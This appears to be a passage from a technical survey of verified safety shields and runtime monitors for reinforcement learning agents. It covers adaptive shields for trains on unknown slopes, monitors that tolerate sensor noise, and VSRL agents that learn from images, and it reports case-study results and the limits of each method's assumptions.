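| Adaptive | 6.6 | 0 |

Identifying the intruder's behaviour thus recovered nearly all the reward that the cautious shield gave up.

In Fulton and Platzer's other case study, a car crosses an intersection with another car in it, then approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian may step into the road. The algorithm restores the full set of models when the first task ends. The guarantee carries over if every state in which the first task can end is a safe starting state for the second. The paper reports no measurements for this case.

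Restoring discarded models matters whenever conditions can change. In the train example, the agent discards the wet model at 121 m and may then accelerate to 19 m/s, which leaves 102.5 m for stopping. If the rails ahead are wet, the train needs 120 m to stop and overshoots by almost 18 m. The dry model is accurate only if the whole remaining stretch is dry, and one brake test shows the condition of the rails only where the train braked.

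### When no candidate is accurate

Suppose ice reduces the train's braking to 1 m/s². With 140 m left at 20 m/s, the first second of braking gives a reading of 19 m/s, which fits neither model, so the agent discards both. Line 6 then permits every action, as under justified speculative control, because no model remains to rule any out. Full braking would still be the best choice, although the train needs 200 m to stop and has only 140 m.

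Later work also has to assume that the possibilities it considers include the true one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) models the environment as a set of possible next states for each action. Its safety guarantee requires that the set always contain the true next state, and the paper calls safe exploration "almost impossible" if the environment is completely unknown.

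The set of models can also become empty when the train is in no danger. If the rails allow braking at 1.75 m/s², the speed reading is 18.25 m/s and the agent again discards both models, even though the wet model's envelope would have kept the train safe. An engineer could prevent this with a model that allows any braking rate from 1.5 to 2 m/s². But that model also fits dry rails, so the agent could never discard it there and would have to keep obeying its stricter limits. Two models covering 1.5 to 1.75 and 1.75 to 2 m/s² would avoid both problems, though the agent would still be somewhat more cautious than necessary within each range. Feng and colleagues replace such lists of models with bounds on continuous parameters.

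### When noise makes a true model look false

If the rails are wet but a sensor error makes a speed of 18.5 m/s read as 18, the agent discards the correct wet-rail model and keeps the dry-rail one. The monitors can allow for sensor error if its limit is known. If each reading may be off by 0.2 m/s, the measured drop in speed over a cycle may be off by 0.4. A drop of 1.6 to 2.4 m/s is then consistent with dry rails, and one of 1.1 to 1.9 with wet rails. A drop of 1.7 fits both, so the agent must limit itself for longer to actions that both models allow. The controller monitors also need safety margins that account for the error.

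When noise has no fixed limit, ruling out a model requires statistics. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an algorithm that discards a model only after the total reward over many steps differs enough from the model's prediction, so the true model survives with high probability. The algorithm is designed for reward, not safety, but waiting for more evidence also suits µlearning, since keeping an inaccurate model longer only makes the agent more cautious.

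*Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) applies statistical identification to safety. Its algorithm accepts one of a finite set of contexts if that context's estimated probability, minus a margin for error, exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it runs an experiment and compares the resulting motion with recordings from each context. The guaranteed probability that an experiment is safe is the product of four factors, so if each is 99%, the guarantee is only about 96%. Feng and colleagues also give a probabilistic guarantee, and they cite support for noisy observations as an advance over µlearning.

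### When no action is safe in every candidate

Suppose a car's sensors detect a vehicle but cannot determine whether it is stopped ahead or approaching fast from behind. In the first model the car must brake, and in the second it must accelerate. Each model permits an action, but no action is safe in both, so `choose` receives an empty list. The µlearning theorem does not cover this case because the definition it relies on excludes it.

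The engineer therefore has to prove that every combination of models that could remain always permits a common action, not just that each model always permits some action. This is easy if all the models share a fallback, such as full braking, which both train models always permit. For the car, the engineer would need to add another action, such as changing lanes, or improve the sensors.

Feng and colleagues require a proof that a safe action exists for their whole family of models. They also require that any state satisfying the invariant still satisfies it when the bounds are tightened. Even so, a shield may be impossible to construct when too little is known. In experiments with shields based on learned transition probabilities, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* found that too few samples left the range of possible probabilities so wide that no shield could meet the required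 level of safety.

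## Trains on unknown slopes: a shield that loosens as evidence arrives

While µlearning chooses among separate models, the adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues covers a continuous range, such as every braking rate from 1.5 to 2 m/s². Engineers prove one model safe with the ends of the range written as symbols, and the shield fills in their values while the train runs. As measurements narrow the range, the shield permits more actions without a new proof.

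Take a train whose real acceleration is θu + φ when the driver commands u. The factor θ describes how strongly the motors and brakes respond, and φ is a constant push, for example from a steady slope. The shield doesn't know either number, but it keeps a lower bound θ_min and an upper bound φ_max. Full braking then slows the train by at least θ_min·B − φ_max, so the loop invariant is:

```
x + v²/(2(θ_min·B − φ_max)) ≤ e
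```

With B = 2, φ_max = 0 and θ_min = 0.75, a train at 20 m/s must allow 133 m for stopping. If measurements raise θ_min to 0.95, 105 m is enough. To estimate θ, the shield takes the accelerations measured under two different commands and divides their difference by the difference between the commands. It therefore cannot estimate θ if the command never changes, however long the train runs.

Since θ and φ are constants, a correct bound on either stays correct. A bound on the slope under a moving train does not.

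### A slope that changes along the track

In the main example, the slope at position x adds f(x) to the train's acceleration, with positive values for downhill track. The verified freight train had a map of its slopes, but this train has none. The proof assumes only that f(x) always lies between −A and a known limit F, that F is less than the braking rate B, and that f changes by at most k per metre. Writing D(v, b) for v²/(2b), the distance a train needs to stop from speed v at braking rate b, the model is:

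```
Ctrl  ≡  y := min(y, f̄); ((a := −B) ∪ (?Test; a := A))
Plant ≡  t := 0; {t' = 1, x' = v, y' = kv, v' = a + f(x) & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}
Safe  ≡  x ≤ e
Inv   ≡  v ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ f(x) ∧ x + D(v, B − min(F, y + k·D(v, B − F))) ≤ e
Test  ≡  x + d + D(w, B − min(F, y + k·d + k·D(w, B − F))) ≤ e
         where d = vT + (A + F)T²/2 and w = v + (A + F)T
```

At the start of each cycle, the part of the shield that processes measurements supplies f̄, an upper bound on the slope's effect at the train's current position. The variable y is a bound that stays valid while the train moves.

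The invariant estimates the stopping distance twice. In one of the experiments, A and B are 4 m/s², F is 2.5 m/s² and k is 0.002 m/s² per metre. If the slope's effect were at its limit throughout, a train at 30 m/s would brake at 1.5 m/s² and need 300 m. Over 300 m, the slope's effect can grow by at most 0.6 m/s². If the track under the train is level, the brakes therefore achieve at least 3.4 m/s², and 132 m is enough. The same reasoning lets the train accelerate for another second with 252 m left, whereas a shield that used only F would require 477 m.

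The bound y must rise between measurements because each measurement describes a place the train has since left. Suppose the track was level there and the train has travelled 500 m since. The slope's effect could now be 1 m/s², and a shield still based on level track would allow 132 m for a stop that could take 158 m. The equation y' = kv prevents this by raising y as fast as the slope's effect could rise, which is 0.06 m/s² per second at 30 m/s. When a new measurement gives a smaller bound, the controller's first assignment lowers y. The invariant uses y rather than f̄ because it must hold at the start of the next cycle, when the train has already left the place f̄ describes.

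The invariant holds while the train brakes, even if y rises, because each metre of travel adds k to y and takes at least one metre off the rough stopping distance D(v, B − F). The sum y + k·D(v, B − F) therefore never rises during braking, the guaranteed braking rate never gets worse, and the argument for the simple train applies. If the train accelerates, the test already accounts for the worst position, speed and y that the cycle can end with.

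### From noisy readings to a bound

Each sensor reading ω_i equals f(x_i) − η_i, where x_i is the position at which the train took it and η_i is random noise. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Because f changes by at most k per metre, every reading implies an inequality about the slope at the current position x:

```
f(x) ≤ ω_i + k|x − x_i| + η_i
```

The shield can't use this directly, since it doesn't know η_i. But it can average several such inequalities, with weights λ_i that are at least zero and add up to 1. The average of the noise terms is again normally distributed, with standard deviation σ√(Σλ_i²). Let z be the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. Then the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

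```
f(x) ≤ Σ λ_i (ω_i + k|x − x_i|) + z·σ·√(Σ λ_i²)
```

For ε = 10⁻⁷, z is about 5.2. With n equal weights, the noise margin is 5.2σ/√n, so using more readings reduces it. But the extra readings come from further back along the track, which increases the distance term. The table shows the total margin above the average reading for two of the experimental settings, assuming the train takes one reading per second at a steady 30 m/s.

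| Readings used | Changeable slope, precise sensor (k = 0.002, σ = 0.001) | Steady slope, noisy sensor (k = 0.00001, σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 0.005 m/s² | 5.20 m/s² |
| Last 25, equal weights | 0.72 m/s² | 1.04 m/s² |

Averaging makes the bound much worse on the changeable slope. A single reading of level track on the steady slope is useless because the shield already assumes that the slope's effect is at most 2.5 m/s².

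Engineers write down the permitted kinds of inference in a small language. For this train, they need three lines:

```
f̄ := F
f̄ := best i: f̄_i + k|x − x_i|
f̄ := aggregate i: ω_i + k|x − x_i| and η_i
```

The first line supplies a default, so the controller always has a bound. The `best` line takes an earlier bound f̄_i and loosens it to account for the distance from where it applied, which is useful if the train returns to the same stretch of track. The `aggregate` line computes the weighted average above. The shield keeps a new value only if it is tighter than the current one.

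The language does not specify which readings to average, how to weight them, or what ε to use. An inference policy chooses these, and engineers can write the policy by hand or train it by reinforcement learning along with the driver.

### Proof obligations for changing knowledge

The basic four obligations still apply, but now they must hold for every possible value of the bounds. Feng and colleagues add two more.

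**Tighter bounds must never make a safe state unsafe.** An invariant based on the lowest possible braking rate meets this requirement, because better information can raise that rate but never lower it. An invariant based on the midpoint of the possible rates can fail. For rates between 1 and 3 m/s², the midpoint is 2, and a train at 20 m/s appears to need 100 m to stop. If a measurement narrows the range to between 1 and 2, the midpoint drops to 1.5 and the distance rises to 133 m. A train with 110 m left would satisfy the midpoint invariant before the measurement and violate it afterwards, at the same position and speed.

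**Every inference step must be sound.** For the `aggregate` line, the engineer proves that the rate limit and the equation ω_i = f(x_i) − η_i imply the inequality for a single reading. This formula contains no probabilities, so KeYmaera X can check it. The general proof about the language, done once for all shields, covers the averaging and the normal distribution.

The tool generated 32 proof obligations for the case studies. KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with trivial help. An experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour, including the hardest, the preservation of the slope train's invariant.

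### The safety budget

Every use of `aggregate` may produce a false bound with probability ε. The shield starts with a safety budget, the total probability of failure that its designers accept, and subtracts ε each time. It skips a requested step if too little of the budget remains. The default and `best` lines don't reduce the budget, since they follow with certainty from bounds that already hold. A train that has exhausted its budget can still drive safely, but it can no longer use new readings to tighten its bounds.

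This accounting works only if the inference policy selects readings without using their values. If each reading gives a bound that is false 1% of the time, and an agent takes 100 readings at one spot and keeps only the lowest, that bound is false 63% of the time, although the shield has counted only a 1% risk. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis until one version gives the result they want. Their inference policy can use where and when the train took each reading, but not the reading's value.

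The shield also forbids reusing a reading in a later cycle, because the train's motion can reveal the reading's value. If a low reading leads the shield to permit acceleration, the agent can infer from the train's higher speed that the reading was low, and could then select it for another average.

The safety theorem has three conditions:

- All the proof obligations hold.
- The real system responds to permitted actions as the plant model allows, and its sensor readings follow the stated distribution.
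- The initial state satisfies the invariant, and the initial bounds are true.

With a budget of ε, the system then stays safe for the entire run with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the agent does. The proof rules out unsafe states as long as every bound is true, and the probabilities that each bound is false add up to at most ε.

An agent that trains in many environments gets a new risk budget for each episode, so the risks add up. The varied-track train experiment had 400,000 training steps and episodes of at most 100 steps. If every episode ran to full length, there would be 4,000 episodes, and at a budget of 10⁻⁷ each, the probability of any crash during training would be at most 4 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,500. Shorter episodes would raise this limit because there would be more of them. At an average of 25 steps, it would be 1.6 × 10⁻³.

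### Four case studies

In each case study, Feng and colleagues compared an agent with an adaptive shield to one with no shield and one whose shield never tightened its bounds. All three received the results of the inference as inputs, so the adaptive agent had no more information than the others. When a shield replaced an unsafe action, the learning algorithm still recorded the action the agent had proposed. The results are averages over three training runs.

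| Case | Return, unshielded | Return, adaptive | Return, fixed bounds | Unshielded crashes, training | Unshielded crashes, testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 | 1.3 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 | 0 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 | 0.7 |
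| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 | 25 |

Neither kind of shielded agent ever crashed, in training or in testing.

A train carries goods up and down the same hill, with a single budget of 10⁻³ for all 80,000 training steps. The sensor noise is spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s². No simple formula gives the exact margin for an average of such readings, so the shield uses a general inequality. For 20 readings at an ε of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly the share of the budget that an early batch uses, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 77 m/s² and Hoeffding's gives 0.37. With Chebyshev's, the train did no better than with fixed bounds. Even Hoeffding's margin is larger than necessary at this ε, because the noise never exceeds 0.3 and adding 0.3 to a single reading therefore gives a bound that is certain.

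In the varied-tracks setting, the track changes in every episode, and the agent learns its own inference policy. Feng and colleagues compared this policy with fixed rules that aggregated the available readings at every step or every twentieth step.

| Inference policy | Return, precise sensor | Return, noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Every 20 steps | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Learned | 9.1 | 9.1 |

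The paper concludes that the learned policy matches the better rule in each setting, although it fell somewhat short with the precise sensor. An engineer who doesn't know which setting to expect would still do best to let the agent learn.

In the river task, a robot has to cross a bridge at night without knowing where the bridge is. The unknown position appears in the safety condition, not in the equations of motion. The shield lets the robot cross only at a point that is on the bridge for every bridge position within the bounds. The robot carries a lamp that reveals the bridge from up to 5 m away, and the measurements become more precise closer to the river. With fixed bounds, the robot never crossed, and its return of −5.0 is the penalty for waiting through all 50 steps. The adaptive agent learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp, follow the bank until it detected the bridge, use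 some of its budget and cross. It learned this search without being programmed to do it, because the shield kept it from reaching the reward until it had enough information about the bridge's position.

In the aircraft example, an intruder that may or may not follow the ACAS X rules will pass the agent's aircraft in 40 seconds, and the two must then be far enough apart in altitude. (The paper gives the required distance as 500 m in one place and 200 m in another.) A compliant intruder never accelerates downwards if it starts above the agent's aircraft, or upwards if it starts below. Until there is evidence of compliance, the shield must allow for acceleration at 3 m/s² in either direction. With 30 seconds left, that adds 1,350 m to the range of altitudes the intruder might reach.

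The evidence consists of a radio call and an analysis of the intruder's path. Each wrongly identifies an intruder as compliant with probability 10⁻⁴. Either alone would exceed the allowed error probability of 10⁻⁷, but if the errors are independent, both are wrong with probability 10⁻⁸. Each also misses a compliant intruder 10% of the time, so the shield can recognise at most 81% of them. The unshielded agent violated the required separation in about one episode in ten, in both training and testing, even though it lost 30 points for a violation and earned only 10 for a safe passage.

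The shields took 2.5% to 14.3% of training time, or 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step, in unoptimised Python. Inference took up most of this time, and checking the action took very little.

A further experiment varied the budget. For the train with the noisy sensor, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to an average of 124 crashes during training. There was one crash in three runs at 10⁻³ and none at 10⁻⁵ or less, so the budget does affect the risk of crashing. A stricter budget lowers the return only slightly, because the noise margin grows slowly. Going from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ widens the margin by only 15%, and the return fell from 9.1 to 8.6.

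### Assumptions that the readings cannot check

Every test was a simulation in which the equations, limits and noise matched the shield's assumptions. The lack of crashes is therefore good evidence that the software implements the theorem, but it doesn't show whether a real train would meet the theorem's conditions.

The form of the equations is one such condition. The slope train's shield learns f but takes the braking rate B as given, so wet rails would break its guarantee as they did for the simple train. An engineer who expects wet rails has to include them in the model from the start, as the model with θ does. The shield has the inference module, a controller monitor and a fallback, but no model monitor to detect wrong equations. It also takes the train's position and speed as exact, and allows noise only in the measurements of the unknown quantities.

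Surveyors could check F and k for a real railway. The assumption about noise is harder to verify, because a budget of 10⁻⁷ depends on errors more than five standard deviations from the mean, which would almost never appear in ordinary calibration. A sensor fault that occurs once in 100,000 readings could pass every test and still be a hundred times too frequent. Averaging also doesn't remove a constant error. With 25 readings from the noisy sensor, a bias of 0.5 m/s² raises the probability of a false bound from 10⁻⁷ to about 0.35%. In the aircraft case, the figure of 10⁻⁸ holds only if the two pieces of evidence fail independently. If one fault could corrupt both, the true probability might be as high as 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the budget.

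Feng and colleagues' objection to Gaussian processes, a statistical method for learning unknown functions, therefore partly applies to their own shields. The shields' assumptions are explicit formulas that an engineer can examine one at a time, but those about rare errors are still hard to validate by experiment.

### Adaptive shields without a dL proof

Several other recent shields also adapt at runtime but need less knowledge of the physics. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes the designer knows which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. Its shield estimates ranges for these probabilities from the agent's experience and periodically recomputes which actions are safe enough.

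They found that a cautious shield can block the actions that would show it to be too cautious, so their agent ignores the shield and acts randomly 5% of the time. Even so, in an aircraft task from earlier research, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield was meant to keep the risk below 5% wherever possible. The agent had found a mediocre route early, and the shield then held it to that route because the alternatives were less explored and so looked riskier. Feng and colleagues' agents never have to ignore the shield, because the train can measure the slope wherever it goes and the robot can look for the bridge from the bank. If the agents could learn about a danger only by entering it, their shield would never loosen.

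The two methods also differ in how far ahead they look. In another of Brorholt and colleagues' tests, one of two roads carried a small risk at each of 100 steps. Shields that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead let the agent take that road, and 40% of episodes ended badly. Looking 100 steps ahead reduced this to zero. A loop invariant doesn't need this setting because it covers any number of cycles.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a shield allowing some risk in the actions themselves cannot always guarantee safety without blocking some acceptable policies. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has one fatal action, and the accepted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in either room, but not both, is acceptable. A shield that permits every acceptable policy must therefore permit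 both fatal actions, and an agent whose policy takes both always dies. Feng and colleagues' shield is not designed to permit every acceptable policy. It allows risk only in inference and rejects any action that could be unsafe within the current bounds. Heck and colleagues write that their shields could be combined with adaptive models if the models' accuracy were formally guaranteed.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) deals with simulated robots whose mass, friction and other properties change from episode to episode. An earlier version, *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, describes how a learned model infers these properties from the robot's motion and forecasts whether an action will bring it too close to an obstacle. The shield uses conformal prediction to set its safety margin from the size of past forecasting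 errors, and its safety guarantee is probabilistic.

In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) tested their shield on a physical robot, a Turtlebot 2. They start from an approximate model and numerically compute the states from which the robot can still avoid danger. Unlike the train's shield, which loosens as evidence arrives, theirs becomes more conservative where the robot's behaviour departs from the model. The robot needed only a little human intervention while learning.

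## Noisy sensors and camera images: monitoring a state that is not seen directly

The shields described so far mostly treat the system's position and speed as exact. Real sensor readings contain errors, and a camera supplies only pixels, so another program has to work out where things are. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to systems with bounded sensor errors and imprecise actuators.

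### Finding a true state that explains the readings

Suppose the water tank's true level is x and its sensor shows z, which may be off by up to Δ. Their monitor passes a pair of readings if some true level near the first one could, according to the model, have led to the second:

```
∃x (z − Δ ≤ x ≤ z + Δ  ∧  ⟨Ctrl; Plant; Measure⟩ ∃x⁺ Υ)
```

Here Measure sets the new reading to any value within Δ of the true level, and Υ again requires the final values to match the recorded ones. The true level x⁺ is unrecorded, so the formula requires only that some value of x⁺ fit.

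The usual proof rules turn the program into arithmetic. The limits on flow and time do not involve x and stay as they were. Away from an empty tank, the rest of the condition simplifies like this:

```
1   ∃x ∃x⁺ (z − Δ ≤ x ≤ z + Δ  ∧  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺  ∧  x⁺ − Δ ≤ z⁺ ≤ x⁺ + Δ)
2   ∃x (z − Δ ≤ x ≤ z + Δ  ∧  z⁺ − f⁺t⁺ − Δ ≤ x ≤ z⁺ − f⁺t⁺ + Δ)
3   −2Δ ≤ z⁺ − z − f⁺t⁺ ≤ 2Δ
```

Line 2 replaces x⁺ with x + f⁺t⁺, so x must lie in two intervals at once. This is possible exactly when their midpoints are at most 2Δ apart. Line 3 is this condition written with recorded values only. If the previous reading is 0.6 litres, the error is at most 0.02 litres and the inflow is 0.1 litres per second for two seconds, the monitor accepts any new reading from 0.76 to 0.84 litres.

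The monitor does a similar calculation when an actuator is imprecise. If a train's driver commands braking at 2 m/s² and the real rate may differ by up to 0.2 m/s², the monitor checks whether some rate in that range would produce the new speed. To pass the check after one second, the speed must have dropped by 1.8 to 2.2 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the loop invariant is preserved when the check passes, provided the invariant does not contain the unobserved rate.

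For larger models, KeYmaera X first splits the formula into one part per controller branch and moves every condition that does not mention the unknown values out of the search. Eliminating the unknowns can still make a monitor much larger. Accounting for sensor error increased the tank's monitor from 35 operators to 100, a train's from 137 to 206, and a ground robot's from 513 to 10,980. An attempt to simplify the robot's monitor ran out of time.

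In simulations with random sensor errors, 94% of the cycles that the tank's monitor accepted actually fit the model. The other 6% deviated from it by amounts small enough to be mistaken for sensor error. The monitor accepted 93% of the cycles that fit the model. For the train, 100% of the accepted cycles fit the model, and the monitor accepted 98% of those that fit.

### How slow drift gets past the monitor

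Checking each reading only against the previous one has a weakness. Suppose the tank's valves are closed and a leak from another pipe adds 0.015 litres per second, or 0.03 per cycle. The sensor can be off by up to 0.02, but in this case its readings are exact.

| Time | Reading | Change | Levels that fit this reading | Levels that fit all readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.60 | – | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
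| 2 s | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.61 to 0.65 | 0.61 to 0.62 |
| 4 s | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.64 to 0.68 | None |

The monitor accepts changes of up to 0.04, so it never raises an alarm. If the valves stay closed, the tank overflows after about 27 seconds. Mitsch and Platzer prove that after n passed checks, the true value may be up to 2Δ(n + 1) away from the value it would have had under the model. For the tank, this bound is 0.44 litres after ten checks.

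A sufficiently cautious controller can keep the tank safe anyway. The theorem for this monitor requires the invariant to hold for every true level within Δ of the reading, and the controller to preserve that stronger condition. For the tank, this lowers the inflow limit from (m − z)/ε to (m − z − 3Δ)/ε. One Δ covers the error in the current reading, another covers the error in the next reading, and the third is needed because the condition must then hold for every level within Δ of that next reading. At a reading of 0.6 the limit is 0.17 litres per second, and above 0.94 the controller has to drain. During the leak, the tank would settle at 0.97 litres if the controller always chose the largest permitted flow.

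Draining works because the controller can change the level, but a controller cannot change the speed of another aircraft. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures an intruder's speed, which the model assumes is constant. The true speed is 0.5, and the sensor may be off by 0.1. When the speed drifts, the monitor accepts the first two drifting readings and raises an alarm only at the third, which differs from the second by more than 0.2.

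The last column of the table shows their remedy, a rolling estimate. In each cycle, the monitor shifts the range of possible levels by the change the model predicts and keeps only the part that fits the new reading. After four seconds the range is empty, which means no level is consistent with both the model and all the readings so far, and the monitor detects the leak. The monitor stores only the two ends of the range. The range tends to narrow as readings accumulate, so the controller can work with a smaller margin.

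This remedy relies heavily on sensor errors staying within the bound. Suppose the level is steady at 0.60 and a single reading of 0.57 is off by 0.03, when the bound is 0.02. The range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.59, which excludes the true level. The ranges implied by later, accurate readings of 0.60 still overlap with it, so no alarm follows and the controller keeps underestimating the level. Mitsch and Platzer assume that the system combines several sensors to correct such outliers before the readings reach the monitor.

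### Defining a fallback and proving recovery

A failed check hands control to the fallback, which Mitsch and Platzer define as any program β that satisfies this condition for all states s and t:

```
(s, t) ∈ ⟦β⟧   implies   ⟨Ctrl⟩ Υ holds from s to t
```

The definition means that the controller monitor would accept every command β can issue. It does not ensure that β always has a command to issue, so engineers still need the separate proof that a permitted action exists.

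Their first recoverability theorem covers commands that the monitor rejects. Suppose the invariant holds in state s and the monitor rejects the agent's command. If β then picks a command from the same state s and the plant behaves as modelled, the invariant still holds after the motion. This is because the control envelope allows β's command, so β followed by the plant is an ordinary cycle of the model, which the safety proof covers. The rejected command doesn't affect the result because it never reaches the actuators.

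The second theorem concerns a physical deviation. Suppose the readings fit the model up to state s, but the next ones, in state t, do not. The theorem guarantees that the invariant still holds if the fallback takes over in s and the plant follows the model from there. But the monitor detects the deviation only in t, so the guarantee covers a switch to the fallback one cycle earlier than the monitor can trigger it.

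The fallback can still keep the system safe from t if the invariant holds in t and the plant behaves as modelled from then on, because the proof then covers t as a starting state. A prediction monitor can ensure in advance that the invariant will hold in t for deviations up to a known size.

A train is travelling at 20 m/s with 125 m of track left and brakes that achieve 2 m/s². It may coast for a second before braking, since coasting and then stopping takes 120 m. If an unmodelled push raises its speed to 20.4 m/s during that second, it has 104.8 m left and needs 104.0 m to stop, so full braking is still safe if the push has ended. If the push had raised the speed to 20.6 m/s, the train would have needed 106.1 m with 104.7 m left and would have overshot by 1.4 m.

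Sensor error makes the first condition harder to confirm. If the speedometer can be off by 0.1 m/s, a reading of 20.4 m/s could mean a true speed of 20.5 m/s, at which the train needs 105.1 m to stop. The fallback might well stop it in time, but the system can no longer prove that it will. If the push continues, or the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the second condition fails, and even an exact speedometer would not restore the guarantee.

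### A verified monitor for an agent that learns from images

Mitsch and Platzer's monitors need a sensor with a known error bound. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues applied a dL monitor to agents that learn from images. Earlier methods for formally constrained learning, including justified speculative control, read object positions directly from the simulator.

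The VSRL method adds an object detector, a neural network that finds the positions of objects in an image. At each step, the agent receives the whole image and proposes an action. The detector extracts the positions of the objects that matter for safety, and a controller monitor derived from a dL model checks the action against them. If the monitor rejects the action, the system takes a random permitted action instead.

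The detector can ignore objects that affect only the reward, because the agent learns about those from the pixels. This reduces the labelled data needed. Hunt and colleagues generated training images from one picture of each safety-relevant object and one background, by pasting the objects in random places.

The dL model allows for detection error with an extra margin. In their simplest example, a robot must not hit an obstacle, and each detected position may be off by ε/2, so the distance between the two may be off by ε. The robot may choose acceleration a for a cycle of T seconds only if:

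```
vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B) < detected distance − ε
```

This is the train's test with ε taken off the available distance. At 10 m/s with B = 2, the robot needs 25 m to stop, so if the distance may be off by 1 m, the detected distance must exceed 26 m when it starts to brake. (In the model as printed, the robot drives away from the obstacle, so the test matters only once the direction is reversed.)

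Hunt and colleagues prove that an agent guarded in this way stays safe throughout training if the detector, the plant model and the controller model meet their assumptions and a safe action always exists. They also prove that if the learning algorithm would find the best policy in an ordinary environment, then with the guard it finds the best policy among those the monitor permits. This is because the guard sits outside the agent, so the algorithm in effect trains in an environment without unsafe actions.

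They tested VSRL in four simple simulated environments:

- **XO.** The agent collects X symbols for 1 point each and loses a point for touching an O.
- **Cruise control.** A car has to keep a fixed distance from the car ahead.
- **Goal finding.** A robot has to reach a goal without touching any obstacle.
- **Point messes.** A robot earns points for cleaning up messes. Hitting an obstacle creates new messes, so an agent can gain reward by crashing and cleaning up afterwards.

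VSRL used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a guard, and the baseline was PPO alone. The figures are medians over at least four training runs.

| Environment | Reward, PPO | Reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
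| Point messes | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The guard therefore barely reduced reward, and in cruise control the guarded agent earned far more than the unguarded one. In the last two environments, both agents struggled to learn the task, so those rewards are poor evidence of how much a guard would reduce a competent agent's reward.

### What the detector has to get right

The dL proof shows that the robot is safe if every detected position is accurate to within the stated bound. It does not cover images, so the zeros in the table also depend on the detector. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that absolute safety with untrusted perception is "epistemologically challenging". They tested their detector on images assembled from the same few pictures it had trained on, a much easier task than recognising a pedestrian at dusk.

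A bound on position error also doesn't cover objects that the detector misses. The VSRL detector reports an object only where its estimated probability reaches 0.5. If it scores an obstacle at 0.4, the monitor receives no position to which it could add a safety margin.

A detector that always meets the bound may still violate the theorem's other assumptions. The plant model also has to allow the changes in *detected* position from one image to the next. If a robot and an obstacle both stand still 10 m apart, the detected distance might be 9.8 m in one image and 10.1 m in the next. Both readings are within a 1 m bound, but an equation of motion with zero speed does not allow the distance to change. Mitsch and Platzer avoid this problem by keeping the true value and the reading as separate variables and modeling the measurement as its own step in the program.

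Unlike justified speculative control, VSRL has no model monitor. If the detector suddenly placed the obstacle 5 m further away, the controller monitor would accept the new position and might permit the robot to accelerate.

### Error bounds for learned perception

The more recent methods below try to supply the missing bound. None of them uses dL, but a dL monitor could use the result of each as its assumption about the sensor.

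*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses perception contracts. A contract lists, for every true state, the outputs that the perception system may give there. The real outputs must always be on the list, and the controller must preserve its invariant whichever listed output it receives. The true state is unknown while the car is driving, so the method uses the contract in reverse to find all the states that could have produced the current output. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these states.

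This is close to the condition that Mitsch and Platzer place on the controller, except that a neural network learns the set of possible states from data. Miao and colleagues tested it on a simulated cruise control with cameras, in varied weather including rain and fog. The original system had violated safety in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average. They attribute the other 12 to cases where the learned set did not fully satisfy the contract, and VSRL has the same kind of gap.

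Conformal prediction bounds perception error with a stated probability. Suppose engineers record 99 runs and note the largest perception error in each. There is at least a 95% probability that no error in a new run will exceed the 95th smallest of these errors. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, calculate a separate bound for each region of the state space, because perception is often worse in some states than others, for example when speed blurs the images. They then compute every state the system could reach under these bounds. In tests on a simulated car guided by images and a small racing car guided by laser range-finding, the resulting sets of reachable states were much tighter than those from an earlier method that varied the bounds over time.

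They verify the system before it runs rather than monitoring it. But their bound covers a whole run, as Mitsch and Platzer's Δ must, so a dL guarantee that used the bound would hold with the same probability as the bound. The main obstacle is that the recorded runs and the new run must come from the same controller. A learning agent's controller changes throughout training, and a shield changes it further by steering the agent into different states.

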